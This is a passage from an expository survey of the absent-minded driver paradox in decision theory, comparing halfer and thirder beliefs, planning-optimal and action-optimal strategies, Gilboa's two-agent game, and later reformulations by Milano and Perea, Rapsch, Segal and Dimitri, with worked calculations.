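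Replacing 3/5 with the Z-consistent 2/3 in the earlier sum gives ⅔·(4/3) + ⅓·2 = 14/9, which is still too high. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, works out what else has to change. In the column of shared probabilities, the first intersection has a total of 2/3, half of which comes from the trip that leaves there. So a driver with Z-consistent beliefs must assign probability 1/2 to leaving if he is at the first intersection, even though he knows that his randomising device selects leaving only one time in three. In general, he has to replace p with p/(2 − p) at the first intersection. This correction makes the value at an intersection 4p − 3p² again, and Schwarz concludes that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders.

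It seems strange to doubt a device whose odds you know, especially before it has been used. Halpern partly defends the halfer position by distinguishing the probability of something given that it is Monday from its probability after learning that it is Monday. Suppose a road sign sometimes identifies the first intersection. A driver who sees the sign is in a different information set, which no trip visits twice, and there he should expect to continue with probability p. The strange value p/(2 − p) applies only to a driver who has seen no sign and supposes, for the sake of calculation, that he is at the first intersection. This shows that halfers can treat real evidence sensibly, but it is still doubtful whether a supposition should change the odds of a future random draw.

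### The forgetful passenger

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that probabilities change on arrival but deny that this is a problem. They replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of two intersections, X and then Y, the car exits with probability ½ and otherwise continues. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart or remember having passed one. The car reaches the end of the road, C, with probability ¼.

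At the start and at each intersection, someone offers the passenger a lottery ticket for $30, which pays $100 if the car reaches C. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so buying it means an expected loss of $5. At an intersection the passenger thinks he is at X with probability 2/3 and at Y with probability 1/3. From X the car reaches C with probability ¼, and from Y with probability ½, so his probability for C is

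⅔·¼ + ⅓·½ = ⅓.

The ticket is now worth $33⅓ to him, so he expects to gain $3⅓ by buying it. He refuses a ticket at the start and accepts one at X, although he knew at the start that he would reach X and buy one there.

He is right both times. If he buys at every intersection, he ends up with one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time, and two winning tickets a quarter of the time. His expected gain over the whole trip is

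½·(−30) + ¼·(−60) + ¼·(200 − 60) = $5.

This is also $3⅓ times the 1½ intersections he passes on average. Tickets are a bad buy at X and a good buy at Y. At the start he buys on the same terms as someone who knows he is at X, while at an intersection he may already be at Y. Aumann and colleagues add that the best plan he can make at the start is to buy at every intersection, and that he will want to follow it when he gets there, so the only choices that differ are ones he makes in different places.

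The calculation supports using frequency beliefs to price tickets one at a time, since the passenger breaks even at $33⅓. But this depends on his collecting on every ticket. If the seller let only one ticket count per trip, charging for it once and paying out on it once, the passenger would lose $5 on average wherever he bought it. Halpern makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty. If she wins $1 every time she wakes and correctly names how the coin landed, always answering "tails" earns her $1 on average and always answering "heads" only 50 cents. If she can win only once per experiment, both answers are equally good. Even a halfer does best to answer "tails" when the bet pays at every waking, so Beauty's answers don't reveal which belief rule she holds.

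A passenger's probabilities can shift even if he is not absentminded. Aumann and colleagues describe a passenger whose probability of winning is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2. This can happen on a trip with three equally likely routes. One passes only a church, another passes only a mill, and the third passes the church and then the mill and ends at the prize. At each landmark the passenger forgets whether he has seen the other. At the church he knows he is on one of two equally likely routes, one of which leads to the prize, so his probability of winning is 1/2. The same is true at the mill.

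No route passes the same landmark twice, so Bayes' rule applies here and both belief rules give 1/2. Z-consistent beliefs therefore cannot remove every difference between the value at the start and the value on arrival. They remove it for the driver because he has only one information set and is certain to reach it. The passenger on the three routes has two information sets, and the prize route goes through both. If he had a good memory, he would know on seeing the mill first that he could not win. His probability of winning after the first landmark would then be 1/2 two times out of three and 0 otherwise, which averages to the original 1/3.

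### A state that depends on the act

The passenger's case is simpler than the driver's because nothing the passenger buys affects where he is. The driver's choices determine how likely he is to be at the second intersection, which conflicts with the usual foundations of expected utility.

In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, an agent lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and compares all its acts using the same states and probabilities. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can do this, because the chance of rain does not depend on the umbrella. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, "being at the second intersection" is not a state in this sense. The driver is there only if he continued at the first intersection, where he presumably reasoned as he does now, so the probability of being there depends on the choice he is evaluating.

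Suppose that he cannot randomise and has decided always to continue. Both belief rules then give each intersection a probability of ½. Exiting now seems to be worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, against 1 for continuing, so he is inclined to exit. But if he accepts this argument now, he would also have accepted it at the first intersection and exited there. So he must be at the first intersection, where exiting is worth 0 and he ought to continue. This returns him to his original decision, and the same argument for exiting applies again.

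The driver's beliefs still depend on his strategy when he randomises. If he considers switching from p = 2/3 to p = 0, his frequency belief that he is at the first intersection rises from 3/5 to 1, and his Z-consistent belief rises from 2/3 to 1. He could keep the old belief while he compares the alternatives, or let it change with each one. Savage's theory does not settle which he should do, because it assumes that beliefs do not depend on actions. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the possibility of giving up expected utility maximisation at information sets like this one, where the agent's behaviour affects how likely it is to be at each point, but they do not commit to it.

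In *A Note On Imperfect Recall*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that the driver's problem is weaker evidence against Savage than it looks if the uncertainties can be interpreted objectively, as frequencies. If the driver has made the trip many times and has continued two times out of three, then three fifths of his arrivals were at the first intersection. That fraction describes his past trips, and what he does tonight hardly changes it, so he can treat it much as he would treat the chance of rain.

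This helps explain what the belief means, but it helps less with choosing a plan. If he is considering changing his habit rather than making one exception, the frequencies will change with the habit. He also has to decide what to count. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, counting experiments and counting wakings both give objective frequencies, but they lead to different answers.

### Two ways back to Bayes' rule

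Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, blame the difficulty on two faults in the usual description of the problem. The states "first intersection" and "second intersection" depend on the driver's acts, and they are not mutually exclusive before the trip. One of the paper's two proposals fixes both faults, and the other fixes only the second.

The more thorough repair changes what the driver is uncertain about. Before he sets off, he considers which exits he will be absentminded at: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Being absentminded at an exit now means that he drives past it whatever he had planned, and then forgets it. Only one of these four states can be true, and his plan doesn't affect which one it is.

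| Plan | Absentminded at neither | Only at the first | Only at the second | At both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Let P₁ be the probability that he is absentminded only at the first exit and P₁₂ the probability that he is absentminded at both. Planning to leave is worth 4P₁ + P₁₂, so it is the better plan if this exceeds 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absentminded at both, which rules out only the one state where both plans lead to the motel. By Bayes' rule, his probability for "only at the first" rises to P₁/(1 − P₁₂), and leaving is now worth 4P₁/(1 − P₁₂). This exceeds 1 exactly when 4P₁ + P₁₂ does, so the driver keeps to his plan.

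If the driver misses each exit independently with probability m, then P₁ = m(1 − m) and P₁₂ = m², and planning to leave has an expected value of 4m − 3m². This is his ex ante value in the original problem, with m in place of p. His lapses of attention replace deliberate randomising, and he should plan to leave if m is between 1/3 and 1. But he no longer chooses the probability, and he overlooks exits rather than seeing them and failing to tell them apart. Milano and Perea acknowledge that this is a reformulation of the story.

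Their other proposal keeps the story and adds time to the states. Each of the three possible trips has two periods, which makes six combinations of trip and period. On the trip that leaves at the first exit, the driver spends the second period on the wrong road. Each combination gets half the probability of its trip. When he sees an exit, he can rule out being on the wrong road, which had probability (1 − p)/2. What remains has probability (1 + p)/2, and ½ of that belongs to the first period, so his probability of being at the first intersection is

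½ / [(1 + p)/2] = 1/(1 + p).

These are the frequency beliefs, derived by ordinary updating over mutually exclusive states. Piccione and Rubinstein had sketched a similar justification that included the time in the state. As Milano and Perea concede, the states still depend on the driver's acts, because each of the six probabilities contains p.

Milano and Perea let the driver's belief about which exit he has reached vary with p, his probability of driving on. His expected payoff at an exit is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At the bar he planned on 2/3, so in this model he changes his mind on the road. Milano and Perea do not regard this as inconsistent. They reject the common assumption that he learns nothing on reaching an exit, and think he should respond to learning that he is not on the wrong road.

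Whether the driver learns anything from seeing an exit depends on what he believed before. At the bar he knew that he would reach an exit, and he did not think he was at a random moment of the trip. Suppose the model leaves out the period on the wrong road and gives the whole probability of that trip to its first period. Seeing an exit then rules nothing out, the driver's probability of being at the first intersection is 1 − p/2, and the best p is again 2/3. The two belief rules therefore differ here only over whether the time on the wrong road counts as a moment he might have been in. Milano and Perea count it, mainly because a driver who didn't would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose him money.

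Their answer creates a problem if the driver can bind himself before he leaves. If he commits to p = 2/3, he will regret it at every exit, because given his beliefs there, p = 0.53 is worth about 1.67 and p = 2/3 is worth only 1.60. If he commits to p = 0.53, the ex ante value falls from 1.33 to about 1.28. Milano and Perea conclude that neither commitment seems rational.

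## Which expected payoff should the driver maximise at an intersection?

Even if the driver has settled on a belief about where he is, he still has to know whether his choice determines only what he does at this intersection or also what he does at the next one. With a good memory, he would make a separate decision at each. But the absent-minded driver has a single information set for both intersections, and the decision tree does not specify whether a choice made at one also applies to the other.

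### A driver without dice

The conflict arises even if the driver cannot randomise. He plans always to continue, which is worth 1, but at an intersection, exiting seems worth 2. If he had planned to exit instead, he would be sure he was at the first intersection and would want to continue.

This result holds whether the driver's choice applies only to the current intersection or also to the next one. A driver who switches from continuing to exiting ends the trip, so he has no later choice to make. A driver who switches from exiting to continuing gains in either case, because he gets 1 if he also continues at the next intersection and 4 if he exits there as planned.

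Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The driver always knew that he would reach an intersection, and he still wants the same things. The second is that he should maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs, whenever he acts. In the usual examples of time inconsistency, tastes change or the agent learns something about chance, whereas the only thing that happens between the driver's plan and his choice is that he reaches an intersection.

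Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They accept that different considerations apply at the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between them. They also suggest that the case without randomising is not very interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the conflict is sharpest in that case. They argue that rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why that set must include a random device.

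### If the choice covers the rest of the trip

Now let the driver randomise, and suppose that he chooses a probability p of continuing that he will use at this intersection and at any later one. If he is at the first intersection, the whole trip lies ahead and is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets home with probability 1 − p and ends at the motel with probability p, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. With a as his probability of being at the first intersection, his expected payoff is

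a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

His belief a comes from the strategy he has followed so far, so he holds it fixed while he compares values of p. The slope is a(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − a), which is zero at

p = (7a − 3)/(6a).

Suppose he set out with the planning-optimal p = 2/3. His frequency belief is a = 3/5, and by the formula he should switch to p = 1/3, which seems to raise his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Milano and Perea describe him as tempted to leave the highway for certain, but by this formula doing so would be worth only 8/5, the same as keeping to the plan.

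A driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would have a different belief, namely a = 3/4, and the formula would then recommend p = 1/2. In general, if p₀ is the old strategy, then a = 1/(1 + p₀), and the recommended new strategy simplifies to

p = 2/3 − p₀/2.

If he keeps revising this way, he goes from 2/3 to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and 11/24, overshooting by less each time. The revisions converge to p = 4/9, the solution of p = 2/3 − p/2.

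He then exits with probability 5/9, and this is the driver's only time-consistent strategy. Its ex ante value is 4·(4/9) − 3·(16/81) = 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the planning-optimal strategy. Requiring his strategy to look best at an intersection therefore lowers his expected payoff by 4/27 per trip. The conflict remains under Z-consistent beliefs, where the same method gives p = 1/2 and an ex ante value of 5/4.

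Under this formula, 2/3 is optimal only if a = 1, meaning the driver is certain he has not yet passed an exit. In Halpern's proposal, he reviews his plan on that assumption, but Piccione and Rubinstein consider this belief unreasonable for someone who drives past the first exit two times out of three.

### If the choice covers only this intersection

Suppose instead that he chooses a probability q of continuing for the present intersection only, and takes it as given that he continues with probability p at the other. If he is at the first intersection, he continues with probability q and then faces the second, where the continuation payoff is 4 − 3p. If he is at the second, his expected payoff is 4 − 3q. Altogether he expects

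a·q(4 − 3p) + (1 − a)(4 − 3q).

This is a straight line in q, with slope a(4 − 3p) − 3(1 − a). Substituting the frequency belief a = 1/(1 + p) turns the slope into

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

If p is below 2/3, the slope is positive and he should continue for certain. If p is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. Either choice differs from what he is assumed to do at the other intersection, even though he can't tell the intersections apart. This mismatch disappears only at p = 2/3, where exiting is worth ⅖·4 = 8/5 and continuing is worth ⅗·2 + ⅖·1 = 8/5. Every q is then equally good, including 2/3, so the planning-optimal strategy is also action-optimal.

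This answer depends on how the driver is divided into selves and on what he believes about where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein get 2/3 by assigning a separate self to each visit and having each self expect the other to follow the original strategy, regardless of its own choice. Economists often treat a person who may change his mind as a collection of selves, one for each information set. The driver has only one information set, so under that approach a single self would control both intersections, and its consistent strategy would be p = 4/9. The 2/3 result also requires frequency beliefs. With Z-consistent beliefs, a driver who planned on 2/3 would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he would want to continue for certain.

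Differentiating the ex ante value shows why the two formulas disagree. Raising the probability of continuing at the first intersection changes the value at a rate of 4 − 3p, because the driver gets the expected payoff from the second intersection instead of 0. Raising it at the second intersection changes the value at a rate of −3p, because he gets there with probability p and loses 3 points by driving past his exit. A plan made at the bar changes both probabilities at once, so the value changes at a combined rate of 4 − 6p.

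The slopes of the two formulas are averages over intersections. Multiplying them by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections per trip, converts them into rates per trip. For the formula that covers only this intersection, the result is again

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p.

For the formula that covers the rest of the trip, it is

(4 − 3p) − 3p − 3p = 4 − 9p.

The second formula double-counts the loss from passing the second exit, once when the driver looks ahead from the first intersection and again when he is at the second. Continuing therefore looks worse than it is, and he exits too often. If the aim is to earn as much as possible per trip, this is a good reason to prefer the formula for the present intersection.

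But under that formula, continuing with probability 2/3 is only one of the driver's acceptable choices. Exiting for certain is equally good, and if he reasoned this way at every intersection, he would always take the first exit and get 0. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues reply that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. He then uses action-optimality to confirm a plan he already has. It cannot always replace planning, because some problems have several action-optimal strategies, not all of which are planning-optimal.

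In his forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai therefore asks why the driver should calculate anything new on the road. The driver could follow the plan by remembering it or working it out again at each intersection. This gives 2/3 without using the probability of being at the first intersection. It also works when the driver cannot randomise, in which case the planning-optimal choice is to continue but no choice is action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves called commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they were asking whether a driver who does reconsider on the road can have good reasons to keep to it.

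### Two agents in random order

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the paradox results from a decision tree that violates the usually unstated foundations of classical decision theory. He holds that these foundations imply that one can and should describe any decision problem so that no path passes through the same information set twice.

His replacement is a game between two agents of the driver, who share the same payoffs. A fair coin toss decides which agent acts at the first intersection. The other acts at the second, if the driver gets that far. An agent that has to act doesn't know which intersection it is at, but it never acts twice. The order has to be random because an agent with a fixed position would know where it was.

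Let one agent continue with probability q and the other with probability r. If the first of these agents leads, the trip is worth q(4 − 3r). If the other leads, it is worth r(4 − 3q). The average is

½·q(4 − 3r) + ½·r(4 − 3q) = 2q + 2r − 3qr.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. The slope in q is 2 − 3r, so the first agent is willing to randomise only if r = 2/3. Likewise, the second is willing to randomise only if q = 2/3. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore q = r = 2/3, and its expected payoff is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's planning-optimal strategy.

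The game also explains the frequency beliefs. An agent acts first with probability ½ and second with probability r/2, since it acts second only if its partner went first and continued. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has to act is first with probability 1/(1 + r), which is 3/5 in the symmetric equilibrium. This belief depends on the partner's behaviour and not on the agent's own, so, as Milano and Perea note, the game satisfies Savage's requirement that an agent's acts must not influence the state of the world. They also point out that the symmetric equilibria match the action-optimal strategies of the original problem.

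But the game has other equilibria. Suppose one agent always continues and the other always exits. The trip ends in the disastrous area if the exiting agent acts first, and the driver gets home if the continuing agent does. The average payoff is 2, and neither agent can raise it by changing alone. If the continuing agent exited, both would always exit and get 0. If the exiting agent continued, the driver would always end up at the motel and get 1.

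Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver cannot achieve a payoff of 2 in the original problem. A company with two named employees could achieve it by giving them different instructions, even if it did not know who would stand where. The driver has no such names, so he cannot give himself different instructions. The game matches his problem only if one also assumes that both agents behave alike, which the definition of equilibrium does not require.

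They also doubt that the game describes anyone's situation. No chance event determines which of the driver's selves acts first, and they find it hard to believe that a person would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The game also cannot help to decide whether the driver controls his later choice, because it assumes from the start that someone else makes that choice.

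### A theory in which no information set can recur

*Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) supports part of Gilboa's position. It develops a general theory of decision trees in which a random scenario, which the agent may not know, determines the tree the agent faces. As in earlier work by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, a choice is the set of outcomes it leaves open. Rapsch proves that no path can visit the same information set twice and calls this the Heraclitus property.

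In this theory, the driver cannot visit the same decision point twice. Continuing at the first intersection leaves two possible outcomes, home and the motel, and the same two remain at the second intersection. Making the same choice again would rule out neither, so it cannot be an option there. "Continue" at the second intersection must be a different choice, one that leaves only the motel, so the driver could tell the intersections apart by the choices available.

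Rapsch distinguishes the phenomenon, a driver who cannot tell whether he has passed an exit, from the model that lets a path cross an information set twice. He considers the phenomenon "not contradictory in itself" and points out that his theory can express Gilboa's version concisely. The order of the two agents can be part of the unknown scenario, and each agent then has its own information set. Since reformulations like Gilboa's remove most of the paradoxical conclusions, Rapsch suspects that these conclusions come from the model. His dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), includes a later version of the theory.

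The result shows that one can describe forgetful agents without repeated information sets. It doesn't single out 2/3 as the driver's answer, because the agents in Gilboa's version still have an equilibrium worth 2, and one needs a reason to rule it out. The theory also can't express one choice that takes effect at two points on the same path, so it excludes the assumption behind p = 4/9 without refuting it.

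### Can the driver decide for an intersection where he isn't?

Aumann and colleagues think the driver obviously can't control his choices at both intersections. At the second, he has already made the first choice. At the first, he has yet to make the second choice, and by then he will have forgotten this one. He can expect both choices to be the same, because "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", but expecting this does not give him control over the choice he isn't making.

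Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) similarly concludes that the danger of abandoning the plan is only apparent. A strategy covers every intersection the driver will see, but once he is on the road he may already have passed one, so he may no longer be able to carry out the whole strategy. As Milano and Perea explain the argument, his situation has changed since he was at the bar, so it should not surprise him if he now evaluates the strategy differently.

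The question of control is clearer in an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, because randomising does not help there. A walker passes two forks and then comes to a gate with a left-hand and a right-hand handle. At each fork he can't tell whether it is the first or the second, and at the gate he has forgotten his route. Turning left twice and using the left-hand handle pays 1. Turning left, then right, and using the right-hand handle pays 3. Every other route pays nothing. His best plan is to choose left every time, which is worth 1.

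At a fork, this plan makes him think that he is equally likely to be at either. If he can switch to "right" for the fork and the gate together, his expected payoff is ½·0 + ½·3 = 3/2, so the switch looks attractive. If he can change only his present turn, his expected payoff from turning right is 0, because he would still use the left-hand handle at the gate. He therefore keeps to his plan. The second calculation seems closer to what would happen, because at the gate he will not remember that he changed his mind, and if he were inclined to turn right at forks, he would already have done so at the first one and got nothing.

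Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the driver may control only his present action, but they see no reason to treat this as the only correct assumption. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over later choices as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process could convince the driver that changing his mind now is a single exception, which reveals nothing about what he will do when he soon faces exactly the same situation.

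*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, compares the driver's problem to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. The agent's choice is correlated with the prediction but doesn't cause it. The driver's choices at the two intersections are correlated in a similar way, but entirely because of his poor memory, with no predictor involved.

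Causal and evidential decision theory treat such correlations differently. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what the agent should expect on learning that he performs it. Milano and Perea report that Schwarz later analysed the driver both ways. The causal driver arrives at 2/3, by much the same reasoning as for action-optimality. The evidential driver assumes that whatever probability he picks now, he uses at both intersections.

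However, this assumption does not lead to 4/9. If the present choice is evidence about the next intersection, it is also evidence about an earlier one. A driver who decides to exit should conclude that he would have exited at the first intersection, and so that he is there now. His belief a must then change with p, but the formula that gives 4/9 holds a fixed. With frequency beliefs, the driver's expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is the expression Milano and Perea maximise, and the best p is about 0.53. With Z-consistent beliefs, evidential reasoning gives 2/3.

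| What the driver takes his present choice to settle (frequency beliefs) | p | Ex ante value | Without dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| This intersection and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 | Neither plan is stable |
| This intersection only | 2/3 | 1.33 | Neither plan is stable |
| This intersection and any later one, with his belief about the past adjusted to match | 0.53 | 1.28 | Continue |

The last column shows an advantage of the evidential approach. If randomising is impossible, an evidential driver can infer from exiting that he is at the first intersection and will get 0, and from continuing that he will end up at the motel and get 1. He therefore continues, as he planned. For a causal driver, neither option is clearly better, because each becomes less attractive the more confident he is that he will choose it. Schwarz suggests that this driver may end up undecided. He would be indifferent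 if he gave continuing a probability of 2/3, or 4/5 if a uniformity condition links his two choices.

Piccione and Rubinstein's question therefore supports 4/9 less than it seems to. If identical situations produce identical choices, the driver should apply this to his past as well as his future. The value 4/9 suits a driver who has followed his old strategy until now, reconsiders it for the first time, and can commit himself for the rest of the trip. This account is coherent, but it needs an explanation of why he did not reconsider at the previous intersection, if there was one.

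### A program that can replace itself

Aumann and colleagues complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to demanding a real-life example of the barber who shaves exactly the people who don't shave themselves, and who therefore cannot exist. By definition, assumptions about the driver's reasoning that lead to consistent behaviour will not produce a paradox.

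They also offer a test in which a present choice does affect a later one. At each intersection, the driver runs a program that calculates the rational probability of continuing. He can then type Y to act on the result, or N to erase the program and install another that automatically continues with some fixed probability s at this intersection and any later one. If the original program is rational, it seems he should type Y whatever s is.

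Suppose that the program recommends 2/3 and that the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing Y is worth 8/5. Typing N is worth

⅗(4s − 3s²) + ⅖(4 − 3s) = 8/5 + (6/5)s − (9/5)s²,

which is more than 8/5 for every s between 0 and 2/3. Typing Y is always best only if the program recommends 4/9.

The test shows that control over later choices need not involve wizardry, because software can remember what the driver forgets. But the option of typing N also changes the decision problem. Take s = 1/3, and let the driver plan at the bar to type N with probability n whenever he gets the choice. If he types N at the first intersection, the trip is worth U(1/3) = 1. If he types Y there, he continues with probability 2/3, and the second intersection is worth 3 if he types N and 2 if he types Y. The ex ante value is

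n·1 + (1 − n)·⅔·[3n + 2(1 − n)] = 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3.

This is highest at n = 1/4, where it equals 11/8. The driver would therefore plan at the bar to type N a quarter of the time, so wanting to type N on the road is not simply a mistake. The replacement program helps because it is more likely to be running at the second intersection than at the first, which lets the driver behave slightly differently at the two. Typing N every time is still a bad plan because it earns only 1. "Always type Y" is not the best plan once N is available, so the test does not show that a best plan fails on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise another test that 4/9 fails.

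### Is there one correct model?

The economist Bart Lipman, who also took part in the 1997 exchange, rejects the idea of "one true way" to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he describes the approach that leads to 4/9 as another option, and both he and Binmore argue that a strategy other than the planning-optimal one can be reasonable.

The other participants' agreement on 2/3 supports Lipman more than it first appears to. They disagree about whether there is a planning stage and what the driver can change on the road, and the decision tree specifies neither. Aumann and colleagues assume that the driver makes a plan before he leaves and then controls one action at a time. Gilboa allows no planning. Battigalli lets the driver plan and also revise his later behaviour, but only at information sets that the plan never reaches, and the driver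 has none of these.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree with Lipman that formal theory can clarify the logic of each way of reasoning but cannot be used to choose between them. They also agree with Binmore that the right way to proceed will remain unclear until theorists have satisfactory algorithmic models of the agents they study. Such a model would specify whether the driver recalculates at each intersection, looks up a stored plan, or can rewrite the procedure he will use next time.

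## What follows if the later self is expected to hold the same value?

The formulas so far have used 4 − 3p as the value of the second intersection, which is the driver's actual expected payoff from there. But when he gets there, he won't know it, so he will assign a different value to the rest of his trip. Segal (2000), in *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again*, proposes that the driver take into account "the utility he will actually have in the future" instead of the utility he should have. On this view, a driver who cannot tell where he is now should expect to be just as confused at the next intersection.

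The economist Nicola Dimitri developed the idea independently in 1999. Dimitri's *Dynamic consistency in extensive form decision problems* (2009) extended it from the driver to a large class of problems. According to Dong's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating different frameworks to interpret imperfect recall* (2022), Dimitri relies on two assumptions. The first, welfare symmetry, requires the expected value to be the same at every point in an information set, because the agent cannot tell the points apart. The second, belief consistency, ties the agent's beliefs to its strategy.

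### An equation with the value on both sides

Let V be the value the driver assigns to his trip at an intersection, and a his probability of being at the first one. If he is at the first, he exits with probability 1 − p and gets 0, or continues with probability p and reaches an intersection where he will again assign V. If he is at the second, he gets home or ends at the motel, which is worth 4 − 3p. So

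V = a·p·V + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

This equation, with the belief a left open, is a reconstruction of the idea that Segal and Dimitri share. Dong writes it with frequency beliefs, a = 1/(1 + p). Multiplying both sides by 1 + p then gives

(1 + p)V = pV + p(4 − 3p),

and subtracting pV leaves V = 4p − 3p². This is the ex ante value U(p), so the best strategy at an intersection is again p = 2/3. At that strategy the equation reads V = 0.4V + 0.8, and V is 4/3, as it was at the bar.

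The nine typical trips used earlier, with 15 arrivals and a total payoff of 12, show what has changed. When the driver wrote down the trip's final payoff at every arrival, his notes averaged 8/5. Now suppose he writes down a payoff only at the last intersection of each trip, and writes "V" whenever another intersection is still to come. Six of the 15 arrivals have another one after them. The notes therefore total 6V + 12, and if their average is to be V, then

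15V = 6V + 12, or V = 12/9 = 4/3.

Each payoff now enters the total once. The driver still averages over arrivals, which gives extra weight to trips with two intersections. But he also values the first intersection at ⅔·(4/3) = 8/9 instead of its true value of 4/3, and the two distortions cancel.

### Arrivals minus returns

The cancellation does not depend on there being two exits or on their payoffs. Take a road with n indistinguishable exits. The kth exit pays xₖ, and driving past all of them pays y. The driver reaches exit k with probability pᵏ⁻¹, so his expected number of arrivals is

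N = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹,

and his frequency belief that he is at exit k is pᵏ⁻¹/N. Continuing from any exit except the last brings him back to the same information set, where he assigns V again. The expected number of these returns is

R = p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹.

All other branches end the trip. Weighted by the probability of reaching them, their payoffs add up to

(1 − p)x₁ + p(1 − p)x₂ + … + pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)xₙ + pⁿy,

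which is the ex ante value U(p). The value equation, multiplied by N, is therefore N·V = R·V + U(p). Since N − R = 1, V equals U(p) for every p.

Every arrival except the first is a return, and each trip has exactly one first arrival, so the driver expects one more arrival than returns. In the three-exit version that pays 0, 0, 10 and 1, for example, the best strategy is p = 20/27, which gives about 2.29 expected arrivals and 1.29 expected returns. Averaging the real continuation payoffs over the driver's arrivals would give 2.40, whereas V is 1.83, the same as the ex ante value.

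The argument also works for an information set I that the agent might never reach. Expected arrivals minus expected returns then equal the probability of reaching I at least once, and

V(I) = (expected payoff from runs that visit I) / (probability of reaching I).

V is therefore the expected payoff given that the agent reaches the information set. V equals the ex ante value only if the agent is certain to reach that set. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the driver takes the highway home or spends the night with a friend, and the night with the friend is worth 1 to him. Before the toss, his best plan is worth ½·(4/3) + ½·1 = 7/6. At an intersection, the plan is worth 4/3 because he has learned that he is not at his friend's.

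This formula helps explain why 8/5 is the right value in Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem, even though it seems too high for the driver. If both agents continue with probability 2/3, each has to act on 5/6 of all trips. On the other trips, the agent's partner went first and exited, so the payoff is 0. Having to act rules those trips out, which raises the agent's expected payoff from 4/3 to (4/3)/(5/6) = 8/5. The single driver can't rule out any trips when he reaches an intersection, since every trip takes him to one.

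### The equation needs frequency beliefs

Someone who prefers Z-consistent beliefs cannot use the same equation. At p = 2/3, these beliefs give the first intersection a probability of 2/3, and the equation becomes

V = (4/9)V + 2/3,

so V is 6/5 instead of 4/3. The strategy with the highest V is now p = 3 − √5, or about 0.76.

Schwarz's correction, which replaces p with p/(2 − p) at the first intersection, makes this worse. If the halfer also uses V for the later intersection, the value at p = 2/3 falls from 4/3 to 1, and V is highest at about p = 0.85. Corrected halfers already count each trip once, so undervaluing the second intersection introduces an error instead of offsetting excess weight on long trips.

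Welfare symmetry therefore isn't enough to restore the plan made at the bar. A driver can expect to hold the same value at both intersections and still choose the wrong strategy if he counts trips instead of arrivals.

### What has to change with the strategy

In the derivation of 2/3, the driver's belief changes with every strategy he considers. For p = 2/3 he uses a = 3/5, and for p = 1/3 he uses a = 3/4. Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency instead holds his belief at the value that fits his original plan, whichever strategy he considers.

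If a stays fixed, solving the equation gives

V = (1 − a)(4 − 3p) / (1 − ap).

The slope of this expression always has the same sign as 4a − 3. If a is below 3/4, the driver wants to exit for certain, and if a is above 3/4, he wants to continue for certain. A driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 arrives with a = 3/5. He now values keeping to his plan at 4/3 and exiting at 8/5, so he abandons the plan.

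He is willing to randomise only at a = 3/4, and then V is 1 whatever he does. The strategy p = 1/3 produces this belief. Its ex ante value is 1, the same as driving to the motel every time. The plan of always exiting is a degenerate case. The driver is then certain that he is at the first intersection, and the equation reduces to V = pV, so V is 0 for every p below 1 and undetermined at p = 1.

The driver might also treat his later value as a fact about the future that he can't influence, and choose only what to do now. If he continues with probability q at the present intersection, he expects

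a·q·V + (1 − a)(4 − 3q).

Suppose he planned to continue with probability 2/3, so that a = 3/5 and V = 4/3. Exiting is worth ⅖·4 = 8/5 and continuing is worth ⅗·(4/3) + ⅖·1 = 6/5, so he exits. If the real continuation payoff of 2 replaced 4/3, both actions would be worth 8/5, which is why 2/3 is action-optimal.

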